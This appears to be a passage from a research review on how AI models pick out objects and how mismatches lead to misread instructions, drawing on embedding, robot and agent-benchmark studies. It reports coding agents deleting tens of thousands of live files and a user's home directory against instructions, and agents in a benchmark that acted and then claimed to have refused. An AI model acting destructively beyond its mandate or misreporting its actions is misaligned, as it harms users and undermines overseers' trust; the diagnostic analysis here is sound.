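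The two studies seem to disagree about whether models track entities because they mean different things by "track". Tang and colleagues asked whether a model keeps an up-to-date record as it reads, while Drożdż and Heilbron asked whether it gives the right answer at the end. A model can answer every question about a key correctly without keeping a record, by finding the last sentence about the key when asked. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their scores can't show which method a model uses. Their stories also never include two keys, so a model that marked the name "key" instead of a particular key would make no errors.

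This makes shared names a useful test of instruction following. Suppose two folders each contain a file called notes.txt, and a model reads that a colleague deleted the one in Archive. If the user then asks for the notes in Work, a model that had attached the deletion to the name instead of the one file might reply that the notes no longer exist. The tester could rename one of the files and repeat the request. If the error disappears, the model can keep track of separate files but confuses those with the same name. A model that can list a folder's contents should do so before answering, so the tester would need to run the test with and without that ability.

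### Three apples and four apples

In the studies discussed so far, researchers tell the model what the things are. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov, 2024) tried to measure individuation itself, and appears to be the only study to do so directly with embeddings. It compared CLIP with two models trained only on text, SBERT and FastText. SBERT produces one embedding for a whole sentence, while FastText gives each word the same embedding in every context.

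The researchers took about 28,500 nouns and paired each with the numbers 2 to 10, as in "2 apples" and "10 apples". They then measured how far apart a model's embeddings were for each pair of numbers. People can easily see the difference between two apples and three but not between nine and ten, so a model that resembled people should put "2 apples" and "3 apples" further apart than "9 apples" and "10 apples".

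CLIP came closest to this pattern. SBERT separated two from every other number but had some difficulty separating three or four from nine or ten. In FastText, all the numbers were far apart. Of 36 comparisons between numbers, 3 broke the expected order in CLIP and 8 in SBERT.

The researchers also tested whether the pattern depended on the kind of thing. Linguists and psychologists often rank people and animals as easier to individuate than plants, and plants as easier than substances. Tikhonov and colleagues gave each noun this score:

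I = [d(3, 4) + d(4, 5) + … + d(10, 11)] ÷ [10 × d(2, 3)]

Here d(3, 4) compares the embeddings of "3 apples" and "4 apples". The researchers averaged the scores over 12 categories, such as food, fish and person, and checked which categories were statistically distinguishable.

| Model | Released | Groups of categories it distinguished | Average group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 8 | 2.3 |
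| SBERT | 2019 | 5 | 2.6 |
| FastText | 2016 | 4 | 7.3 |

CLIP ranked animals and people as the most individuated, while SBERT put animals in the middle. FastText ranked substances near the top, roughly the reverse of the human order. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that learning from images as well as text helped CLIP represent individuation.

The ranking is hard to interpret because the paper describes the score inconsistently. It defines d as similarity and explains that a high score means the model has trouble separating larger numbers. Yet it treats a high score as a sign of more individuation, even though it predicted that the difference between five and six people should be clearer than the difference between five and six apples. If d were a distance, the ranking would fit that prediction but not the paper's explanation of the score.

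A more basic problem is that the distances may reflect only the numerals. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B sentences such as "The number 7 is a quantity", which mention no objects. Neither model had learned from images, but both still placed small numbers further apart than large ones, with nearly logarithmic spacing. Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, which may be enough to produce this pattern.

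AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found compressed number lines in several other models, though the results varied with the model and the method. In Pythia and Mistral, random strings of letters also lined up fairly well by length, so part of the effect may come from large numbers taking up more tokens.

The spacing also does not show how well a model can compare quantities. In Cacioli's tests, Llama could judge which of two quantities was larger when they differed by about 20%, a human-like threshold that Mistral did not show. Both models spaced durations and distances in the same logarithmic way, yet did no better than chance at comparing them.

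More recent research on plurals has stronger causal evidence, but that evidence is about grammar. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they removed the features for a plural noun from "the men in the park", Pythia-70M continued with a singular verb such as "is". Larger Gemma and Llama models gave similar results. A plural feature doesn't show how many objects a model represents, because "the scissors are" may refer to one object and "the furniture is" may refer to ten.

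Distances between number phrases are poor evidence of individuation, because a phrase like "three apples" already specifies what counts as one. A better test would describe the same things in different units, such as "two pairs of shoes" and "four shoes", and check whether the model treats them as the same quantity when asked about shoes.

### Robins, penguins and birds

Models agree with people much better about which kinds of thing belong together. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with results from classic 1970s psychology experiments, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

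The researchers sorted each model's embeddings of the items into clusters, without using the correct categories, and compared the clusters with the human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models 100 times its size.

Most models' embeddings reflected typicality only weakly. In embeddings that reflect it well, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT's was 0.38. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison using the overlap between sparse-autoencoder features. In their main model, the small Gemma 3 270M, the correlation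 with typicality was around zero for most categories, and the features matched human categories no better than the ordinary embeddings did.

Both studies needed access to models' internal activity, so they don't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT-5. They also don't show that a model would give the wrong answer if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The distance between two words is only one of many things that could affect its answer.

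Bolik and colleagues also found that adding adjectives to a noun switched off some of the noun's features, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Feature overlap is therefore a risky test of whether a model treats two phrases as referring to the same object. The overlap between "the shovel" and "the yellow shovel" could drop even if the model took them for one object.

Even perfect agreement about categories wouldn't show that a model and a person pick out the same individuals. Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec and GloVe, which are over a decade old, matched human categories about as well as many modern models. Yet both store one fixed embedding for each word, so they can't separate two things that share a name. "Georgia", for example, has the same embedding whether it means the country or the state.

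People can also pick out the same object but disagree about what to call it. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024) describes a collection of 25,000 objects in photographs, each marked with a red box to show which object to name. About 35 people named each object, giving it 5.7 different names on average. For one piece of furniture, most people said "chair" and about 30% said "sofa", while others said "couch" or "armchair".

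Conversely, a user and a model can agree that everything in the folder is a photo but disagree about how many photos it contains, because one counts names and the other counts files.

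## Tracing a misread instruction to its cause

When a model acts on the wrong thing, the damage alone rarely shows why. A model that deleted the wrong photos may have counted names where the user counted files. Or it may have skipped half the request, misread a file name or written a faulty command. To tell these causes apart, it helps to know what errors a mismatch in how the user and the model pick out objects would produce.

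### Four routes from a mismatch to a misreading

A difference in how the user and the model divide things can misdirect an action in four ways.

| Route | Instruction | What the user means | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | "Send Ana the report" | The report and its appendix, which is a separate file | Sends only the main file |
| Wrong identity | "Delete the spare copy" | A second set of files | Deletes the only set, which it reached by a second route |
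| Wrong unit | "Keep the last three emails" | Three messages | Keeps three whole conversations |
| Lost continuity | "Print the draft I was editing" | The file the user has since renamed | Prints an older file that now has the draft's former name |

A boundary error is mistaking a part for the whole or the whole for a part. The resulting action usually leaves out part of what was meant or includes something extra. The photo editors that moved only part of an object made this error because SAM's segment covered only that part.

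A model that makes an identity error may mistake one file for two and delete the only copy because it thinks there is a spare. It may also mistake two files for one and save the new version of one over the other.

Unit errors, like the one with the folder of photos, appear only when the two ways of counting give different totals, so nobody will notice one in a mailbox where every conversation has a single message. Continuity errors appear only after something has changed, so the model should handle the same request correctly if the user makes it before renaming the file.

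### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar covered the post, which is no longer online, in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Other news reports rely on the same developer's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

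The project was software for analysing past prices of stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent finished ten of its eleven tasks without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the mirror.

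Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest description of what happened next. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case in the live project. The agent's script left the junctions in place but deleted the files in the folders they led to.

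The script logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records a project's history, stores its data. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

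Suppose the live project contains a file called prices.csv, and a junction makes the same file appear in the mirror too. Someone who lists both places sees two files and may think it is safe to delete one. But both paths lead to a single directory entry, as they do when fdupes scans one folder twice, so deleting either "copy" destroys the data.

By the developer's account, the agent seems to have made an identity error, taking one set of files for two. The account also fits a boundary error, in which the agent treated the live folders as part of the mirror. Anyone who mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder will make both errors.

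### The agent's picture of the files, or the command?

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the AI's failure to recognise that the junctions were links, while the French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes it to an error in the script the agent generated. Both explanations could be true. But the agent might also have known about the junctions and wrongly expected its delete command to stop at them. In that case, it separated the files to delete from the files to keep just as the developer did, but made a programming mistake.

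The location of the damage can't show its cause. A script that follows junctions destroys live files only where there are junctions, whether the agent overlooked them, misjudged the command, or picked out objects differently from the user.

The surviving junctions are weak evidence that the agent accounted for links. If the script removed the mirror's ordinary folders but kept the junctions, it treated the two differently, and the agent may have had links in mind. If the script deleted only files and left every folder in place, the junctions would have survived whether or not the agent considered links.

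A full log of the session would be more useful. The Windows command "dir" labels junctions, so the log might show whether the agent had seen that they were links before it wrote the script.

| What the log shows before the deletion | Likelier fault |
|---|---|
| The agent saw no sign of the junctions, and its script ignores links | The agent's picture of the files |
| The agent noted the junctions, and its script tries to skip them | The script or the delete command |
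| The agent saw the junctions labelled but never mentioned them | Could be either, or carelessness |

Someone could also rerun the task on a small scale, using a mirror that contains one real copy of a folder and one junction. In a new session, they would ask the agent which live files would disappear if someone emptied the mirror. In another session, they would ask it to empty the mirror. If the agent deletes live files, it probably misunderstands what the mirror contains if it also got the question wrong, and has made some other mistake if it answered correctly.

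People should take the same test. A junction looks like an ordinary folder, so a developer who opened one and deleted its contents would lose the live files it points to, too. If many developers make this mistake, the agent has divided the files as people do, and both are wrong about where the files are stored.

In another case, the log showed which command was at fault. Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, and Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis. The command listed three project folders to delete, followed by "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. The command doesn't show why the agent included "~/". It may have been a slip, but if the project contained a folder named "~", the agent could have meant that folder and failed to put its name in quotation marks.

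An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the log. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. That sounds like an identity error, but the agent apologised for a typo, which would be a different cause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which normally means that a program used one name for two different values. A script with that fault can act on the wrong folder even if the model that wrote it never confused the two.

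### Robots that fetch the usual object

Researchers can keep a robot's scene the same and change only the instruction. If the robot still does what it did before, the instruction isn't determining its action. Most of these studies use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test on four models, two of which had also learned to predict how a scene will change. They used ten simulated scenes, each with the object named in the original instruction and five others. They changed the instruction to name one of those five, which was always visible and within reach. They also tested two of the models on real robots in six scenes.

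The table shows which object the robot clearly approached or tried to pick up, and how often it completed the task with the object in the new request.

| Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
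| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% |

In one scene, π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce whether the instruction asked for tomato sauce or BBQ sauce. Robots' training data often pairs each scene with a single request, so a model can learn what to do from the scene alone. Errors like this are clear misreadings, but they don't suggest that the model picks out objects differently from people. The robots usually picked up a whole, separate object and handled it well, but it was not the one requested.

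The models did respond to language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success at the original task fell from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks where the same scene can have several different goals, it fell to between 4% and 12%. This suggests that the models had learned to rely on words mainly when the scene alone didn't determine the task.

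Jiang and colleagues also trained probes on two of the models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the activity for the instruction's words. But the activity for the words "BBQ sauce" could easily reveal which words they are, so this result shows only that the models hadn't lost the name, not that they had connected it with the right bottle. In the sauce example, the model's attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish what causes the failure.

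### When the words do redirect the robot

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with π0.5 in *InstructMove*. They built scenes in which several objects are equally easy to pick up and only the instruction determines which one is correct. In one task, the robot must pick up one of six objects of different kinds. They trained each model on scenes like these, then scored separately whether it reached the right object and whether it lifted that object.

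In 100 simulated scenes with objects it hadn't trained on, π0.5 reached the right object 74% of the time and lifted it 48% of the time. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scenes, the figures were 72% and 53%. The model clearly changed targets when the instruction changed, whereas in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues it went for the newly requested object only 13% of the time. The training scenes most likely explain the difference, because in InstructMove a model can't learn the target from the scene. But the studies also used different robots, objects and training methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

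π0.5 still acted when there was nothing suitable to pick up. When the instruction was blank or named an object that wasn't there, it reached for something in at least 99% of the scenes and lifted something in about 65%. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, found the same habit on a real robot with a single object on the table. When they asked for a different object, π0.5 and two related models usually picked up the one that was there, often in more than 75% of 20 attempts. A model may therefore use words to choose between objects without using them to decide whether to act at all.

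Zhao and colleagues also examined π0.5's mistakes on familiar kinds of object. The model failed to reach the requested object in 18 of 100 trials, and in 15 of those it lifted another object that shared a noticeable feature with the target. Asked for a "yellow lemon", for example, it reached for a yellow lotion bottle. Zhao and colleagues think the model responded to one part of the description, such as the colour, without connecting the whole description to one object.

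That is plausible, but 15 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each scene had five wrong objects, and the shared feature could be colour, shape or how a robot might handle the object, so a robot that chose at random would often pick something that shared a feature with the target. It would help to know how many of the objects the robot passed over also resembled the target. Even if Zhao and colleagues are right, the mistake is about which object the words refer to, not about what counts as an object, since anyone would count a lemon and a lotion bottle as two objects.

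### Scores below chance

A very low score can be more informative than a mediocre one. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot chooses between a red and a blue object, one above the other. The models had learned to reach down when the instruction said "red". The researchers then put the red object on top, so a model that still reached down would choose the wrong object.

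GR00T N1.6 picked the correct object every time when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it used "red" or "blue". A model that couldn't distinguish the colours should be right about half the time. GR00T N1.6 nearly always chose the wrong object, which fits a model that had learned a movement for each colour word and made that movement regardless of where the object was.

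In another task from the same paper, robots learned to pack burgers before fries. When a trial began with only one burger on the tray, they went straight to the fries, as if they had already packed a burger. They may simply have learned that the sight of one burger means fries come next, without tracking any burger. Or they may have confused the new tray with one they had been working on. Showing them the whole sequence wouldn't help if they go only by the current picture, so a tester would need to vary the history while keeping the final picture the same.

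### Other causes and their signs

A mismatch is only one possible explanation for a misreading. The table gives the main alternatives and a sign of each.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Ignored language | The action stays the same when the request changes or names something absent |
| Plain ambiguity | People given the same words and scene also choose different things |
| Poor perception | The model misdescribes the scene too, and a closer or sharper view helps |
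| Excessive permissions | The action reached things that the task never required |
| Carelessness | The model knows the relevant fact when asked, but fails to check or use it on some runs |
| Faulty execution | The model selects the right thing, but its command or the robot's hand fails |

Several causes can operate at once. Permissions usually explain how far the damage spread, not why the model chose the wrong target. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux system. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, but a written instruction can't stop a script from changing files. Making the live folder read-only for the agent could have saved the files even if the agent misunderstood what they were.

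Carelessness is the hardest of these to establish. If the agent saw the junctions labelled and wrote an unsafe script anyway, it might have forgotten them, or it might never have understood what the label implied. Asking it about junctions in a new session would help distinguish the two, and so would repeating the task. An agent that forgets should succeed on some runs, while one that consistently takes junctions for ordinary folders should fail the same way on nearly all of them.

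Poor perception can also look like a mismatch in how people and models pick out objects. A model that reports one cup where there are two may have treated them as one object, or the second cup may have been too blurred to see. In PhysCount, sharper pictures removed some of one model's counting errors, but many remained that blur alone doesn't explain.

Faulty execution is easier to spot in robots, because the hand's position shows which object the robot was trying to pick up. On InstructMove's task with familiar kinds of object, GR00T N1.7 reached the right object 76% of the time but lifted it only 17% of the time, so most of its failures to lift the target were errors of execution, not misreadings. Software agents need an equivalent record, such as a list of the files a command is about to delete, with links traced to their real locations.

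### A diagnostic sequence

The following checks start with the cheapest and rule out other causes before testing for a mismatch.

1. **Compare the targets.** Write down what the user meant and what the model tried to act on. If these are the same, the failure was in the execution.
2. **Test the command.** Run it on throwaway files. If the model had identified the right files and the command reached others, the command is at fault.
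3. **Change the request and keep the scene.** If the action doesn't change, the model isn't following the words.
4. **Ask people.** Give them the same words and scene. If they disagree, the request was ambiguous.
5. **Ask the model.** In a new session, with no action to perform, ask how many things there are and which are the same. Repeat this with a clearer view or a fuller listing. Consistent answers that predict the original error point to a mismatch.
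6. **Change only the division.** Alter whatever makes the two ways of dividing the scene come apart, and check whether the error disappears. This takes a controlled comparison, because the change mustn't also make the command safer or the object easier to see.

None of the deletions or robot studies described here passes every check. The deletion on the Mac fails the second check, because the command itself included the home directory and there is no evidence that the agent meant to delete it. The robots that kept fetching the original object fail the third.

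InstructMove comes closer to identifying a cause, since changing the request changed what π0.5 picked up. But the researchers didn't ask the model how it divided the scenes, and its mistakes can be explained without assuming it divided them unusually. In one case, confusing a lemon with a lotion bottle is enough to explain the error.

The junction incident is the best candidate for a mismatch. If the developer's account is right, the agent acted on files it had been told to leave alone, and an identity error would explain why. But the news reports describe the script without reproducing it, so the second check is unresolved, and nobody has reported results for the later checks.

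The photo-editing test with SAM and SpelkeNet comes closest to passing the final check. The researchers could change the segment alone because one model supplied it and another moved the object. Changing one step alone is much harder with an agent like Claude Code, where the same model interprets the request, identifies the files and writes the command.

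## Whether models notice a double meaning and ask

The usual safeguard against misread instructions is to have the model ask before it acts. If there are two cups on a table and someone says "pass me the cup", a careful robot notices both cups and asks which one instead of guessing. Recent benchmarks show that models often don't ask, but they rarely show whether the model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed anyway.

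### Three ways a phrase can fit several things

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides unclear references to objects into three types. Instance ambiguity arises when a request names a kind of object and the scene contains several, as with "the cup". Attribute ambiguity comes from a subjective or relative description, such as "the large chair" in a room with several big chairs, where "the largest chair" would be clear. Spatial ambiguity comes from a description that depends on where someone is standing, such as "the lamp to the left of the sofa". An instruction can also be clear about the object but unclear about the action. "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

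The Ambi3D benchmark has about 22,000 instructions for 703 indoor scenes. Three trained annotators judged whether each instruction was ambiguous, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out requests that some people find clear and others don't. The table shows how often five systems labelled instructions correctly without training on the task.

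| System | Instance ambiguity | Attribute ambiguity | Spatial ambiguity | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 90% | 97% | 88% | 21% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3% | 6% | <1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28% | 67% | 49% | 78% |
| LLaVA-3D | 60% | 96% | 63% | 54% |
| AmbiVer | 54% | 88% | 78% | 68% |

LLaVA-Video's high scores for ambiguous instructions mean little, because it also called most clear instructions ambiguous. LLaVA-NeXT-Video called nearly everything clear. AmbiVer, the researchers' own system, had the highest overall accuracy, 66%, but always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 53%. After training on similar examples, the other models reached 77% to 83% and AmbiVer 85%. The video models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

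### How often models hold back

Users rarely tell models to look for ambiguity, as Ambi3D does. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop without that reminder. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as planners for a robot. Each time, they received a photograph and a flawed instruction, such as a request for an object that wasn't there. A model's score is the share of 6,069 instructions for which it declined or asked for clarification instead of planning the action.

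Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 39.0%, and Qwen 3.5 27B did worst, at 9.2%. The six models averaged 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when the description fitted several objects. GPT-5.4's most common failure was picking one plausible target without asking. Some of these guesses would be harmless, since a person clearing a table may not care which block the robot moves first.

Models scored much higher when the prompt told them when to decline. On a subset of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, rose from 18.2% to 90.8%. Every instruction in the test called for stopping, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The higher scores might mean that the models could usually detect the problem but tended to act anyway, or only that the prompt made them refuse more often.

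*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing software agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If the task the agent should refuse or ask about involves an action such as sending an email, expressing doubt isn't enough, and the agent must also not send the email.

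The 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should not. In the category where the request leaves out a necessary detail, such as which patient's record to send, paired accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. It ranged from 19.2% to 53.3% in the category where the action has several meanings. For example, "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing.

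Some agents raised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should not have acted, it did so and then claimed to have refused.

### How much asking might help

Huang, Li and colleagues (*AM-BENCH*, 2026) tried to estimate how much agents could improve their work by asking questions. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Of the three, context is the closest to what a phrase refers to, because it includes which files and sources to use.

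One study tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the information it receives. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and followed all the rules in the complete version of the instructions. The success rate was 76.5% with complete instructions, 27.8% with ambiguous context and 19.4% with missing context. The agents seldom asked about what was unclear. Across the six unclear versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

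Nobody answered these questions. Instead, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task:

estimated gain = share of runs with a question × (success with complete instructions − success in those runs)

Suppose an agent asks in 15% of runs and fails all of those runs, but succeeds 60% of the time with complete instructions. Its estimated gain is 0.15 × 60, or 9 percentage points. For unclear context, the actual estimates were 8.0 points for completion and 8.1 points for success, which would raise success to about 32%, still far below 76.5%.

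Even these gains may be overstated. The method assumes that any relevant question restores all the missing information, so an agent that asked only about the format of a report would also get credit for learning which file to use.

The estimated gain in success was larger when the goal was missing (24.1 points) than when it was ambiguous (6.6 points). One likely reason is that agents ask more often when something is obviously missing than when they already have a plausible reading. The robot planners showed a similar pattern.

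### Leaving out the reading the user meant

A model can notice that a phrase is ambiguous and still miss what the user meant. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) studies sentences in which someone attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" to London. "It" could mean the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. Earlier research found that people tend to choose the train.

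The researchers tested two small models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 44 such sentences. When asked to list everything "it" could refer to, Aya always gave just one of the parts, while Qwen gave both parts about half the time. Both models mentioned the whole only about 11% of the time. When the question was multiple choice, they almost never chose "any of the above".

When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, Aya and Qwen both answered yes every time. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of simpler sentences, so they weren't simply answering yes to everything. But their explanations of the ambiguity mentioned the whole object, such as a train made up of an engine and a boxcar, only 13.6% of the time for Aya and 18.2% for Qwen. A model like this might ask, "Do you mean the engine or the boxcar?", which would still be useful because a user who meant the train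 could correct it.

The models did have some information about the whole. When continuing a sentence that ended in "sent the", both gave the word for the whole a higher probability than the word for either part. The order reversed when the sentence said someone had detached the parts. So failing to list the train doesn't prove that a model can't represent it. People might not list it either, and the researchers didn't give people the same prompts.

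### When the model sees nothing to ask about

Asking can't help if the model divides the scene so that only one thing fits the request. The table shows what could happen when someone says "pass me the cup".

| What is on the table | What the model picks out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Two cups | Two cups | It can ask which one |
| Two cups | One object | It acts without asking |
| One cup | Two objects | It asks an unnecessary question |

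Telling a model to ask when unsure might help if it picks out two cups and guesses which one is meant, but it does nothing if the model treats the two cups as one, because the request then seems clear to it. Similarly, if Claude Code took the junctions in the deleted project for ordinary folders, emptying the mirror had only one meaning for it.

Both kinds of counting error can arise in AmbiVer, which detects objects in many video frames and then joins detections that seem to show the same object from different angles. When Ding and colleagues removed the joining step, overall accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, because the system counted one object as several and reported ambiguity that wasn't there.

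But joining detections can hide a real ambiguity. AmbiVer joins two detections if their lines of sight pass within 30 centimetres of each other and they meet looser conditions on angle and size, so two cups 20 centimetres apart could be treated as one. The model that makes the final judgement also sees pictures of the scene, so it might still notice the second cup. However, Ding and colleagues point out that later reasoning can't recover an object the system never detected.

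None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a model fails to ask because it divides the scene differently from the user. To test that, researchers would first have to find out what the model treats as one thing, then check whether it asks when the user's division is different. Instead, the researchers who built these benchmarks decided what each scene or task contains. Yeke and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the objects in their photographs. If Claude listed two blocks as one, their method would miss the ambiguity.

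AgentAbstain shows that agents often continue after a tool's output reveals a problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after such an output. The agents may have understood the problem and continued anyway, or they may have missed what the output meant.

### Asking less and restating the targets

Making a model ask about everything would also catch some mismatches, but it would waste the user's time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how many turns of conversation 11 coding agents needed to obtain missing details. The average was 1.5 for GPT5-Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. These averages include only details the agent eventually obtained, so an agent could seem efficient by obtaining only the easy ones.

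A question is also worthwhile only if the answer could change what happens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers is pointless, but asking when they need to arrive could settle the choice. CLEAT trains a small model to predict the value of each possible question:

value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of carrying on

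CLEAT's training compares runs that start from the same point, some with the question and some without, and scores them against what the user wanted. An agent could therefore learn to ask about links before deleting files, even when it detects no ambiguity in the request. But CLEAT chooses from a prepared set of topics, so someone would have to include links in that set.

A simpler alternative is for the model to restate the exact targets before any step that is hard to undo. This can reveal a mismatch even if the model sees no ambiguity, but the restatement must not rely on the model's description. "I'm about to empty the old mirror" would have sounded right to the developer who lost the files. A program that traced every path to its real location could have shown that most of the files were in the live project. Similarly, a robot could outline on the camera image what it is about to lift,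 so the user can see whether the outline covers two cups.

Requiring this check in software for actions such as deletions and payments would be safer than letting the model decide when it is needed. On AgentAbstain's high-stakes requests, where the agent should flag the risk and get confirmation before acting, paired accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%.

Questions are still useful when the model notices two readings, because an early answer keeps it from doing the wrong work. Restating the targets works better just before an irreversible step, when one check can catch mistakes that nobody thought to ask about. This check fails if the user approves without reading, which is likely with a list of thousands of files. Grouping the files by their real location would make the list much shorter. But a user who shares the model's mistake may approve even a short list, so testers should measure how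 often people catch a wrong target.

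## Designing a test that links object mismatch to misread instructions

To find out whether mismatches cause misread instructions, a tester has to measure both on the same items. No published study appears to have done this, so the test below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from existing studies.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) probably came closest to such a test in *ROSE*. They showed models grids of nearly identical pictures with a few odd ones out. In a check on two models, they asked each model how many odd ones a region contained and, in a separate session, told it to click on them. When Qwen3.6-Plus had counted correctly, it clicked exactly the right squares 52.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But each picture had its own square, so there was no doubt about what counted as one object. The human score also came from a single person.

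*STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) sorted 600 robot instructions by whether a model identified the right target and whether the robot's arm moved towards it. In 44.0% of cases, the target was right but the movement was wrong or unclear. However, one model identified the target and another controlled the arm, so the result can't show whether a model's own view of a scene explains its actions.

Most research on wrong units examines only the model's answers. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, covers longer tasks, but it classifies a wrong unit of analysis under a broader type of statistical error.

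### Choosing items with two possible targets

Each test item needs two reasonable ways to divide the material into objects, and they must lead to different targets. Suppose a folder lists six names for three photos. The names beach.jpg and beach2.jpg are hard links to one file, cliff.jpg and cliff2.jpg to another, and dunes.jpg and dunes2.jpg to a third. The instruction is "Copy the first two photos to the Album folder." Someone who counts files expects the beach and cliff photos, while someone who counts names gets the beach photo twice.

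The same approach works for scenes and texts.

| Material | Instruction | One division | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder of photos | "Copy the first two photos" | The beach and the cliff (files) | The beach twice (names) |
| Row of forks, the first broken in half | "Throw away the first two forks" | Both halves and the next fork (whole forks) | Only the two halves (pieces) |
| Notes from a meeting on Monday and Tuesday, then another on Thursday | "Summarise the first two meetings" | All three days (meetings) | Monday and Tuesday (sessions) |

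Each item should also have a control version in which the two ways of dividing things into objects agree. For the folder, the tester could make the second name in each pair lead to a different photo, so that six names lead to six files. If the model copies the wrong photos from this folder too, confusing names with files can't be the reason.

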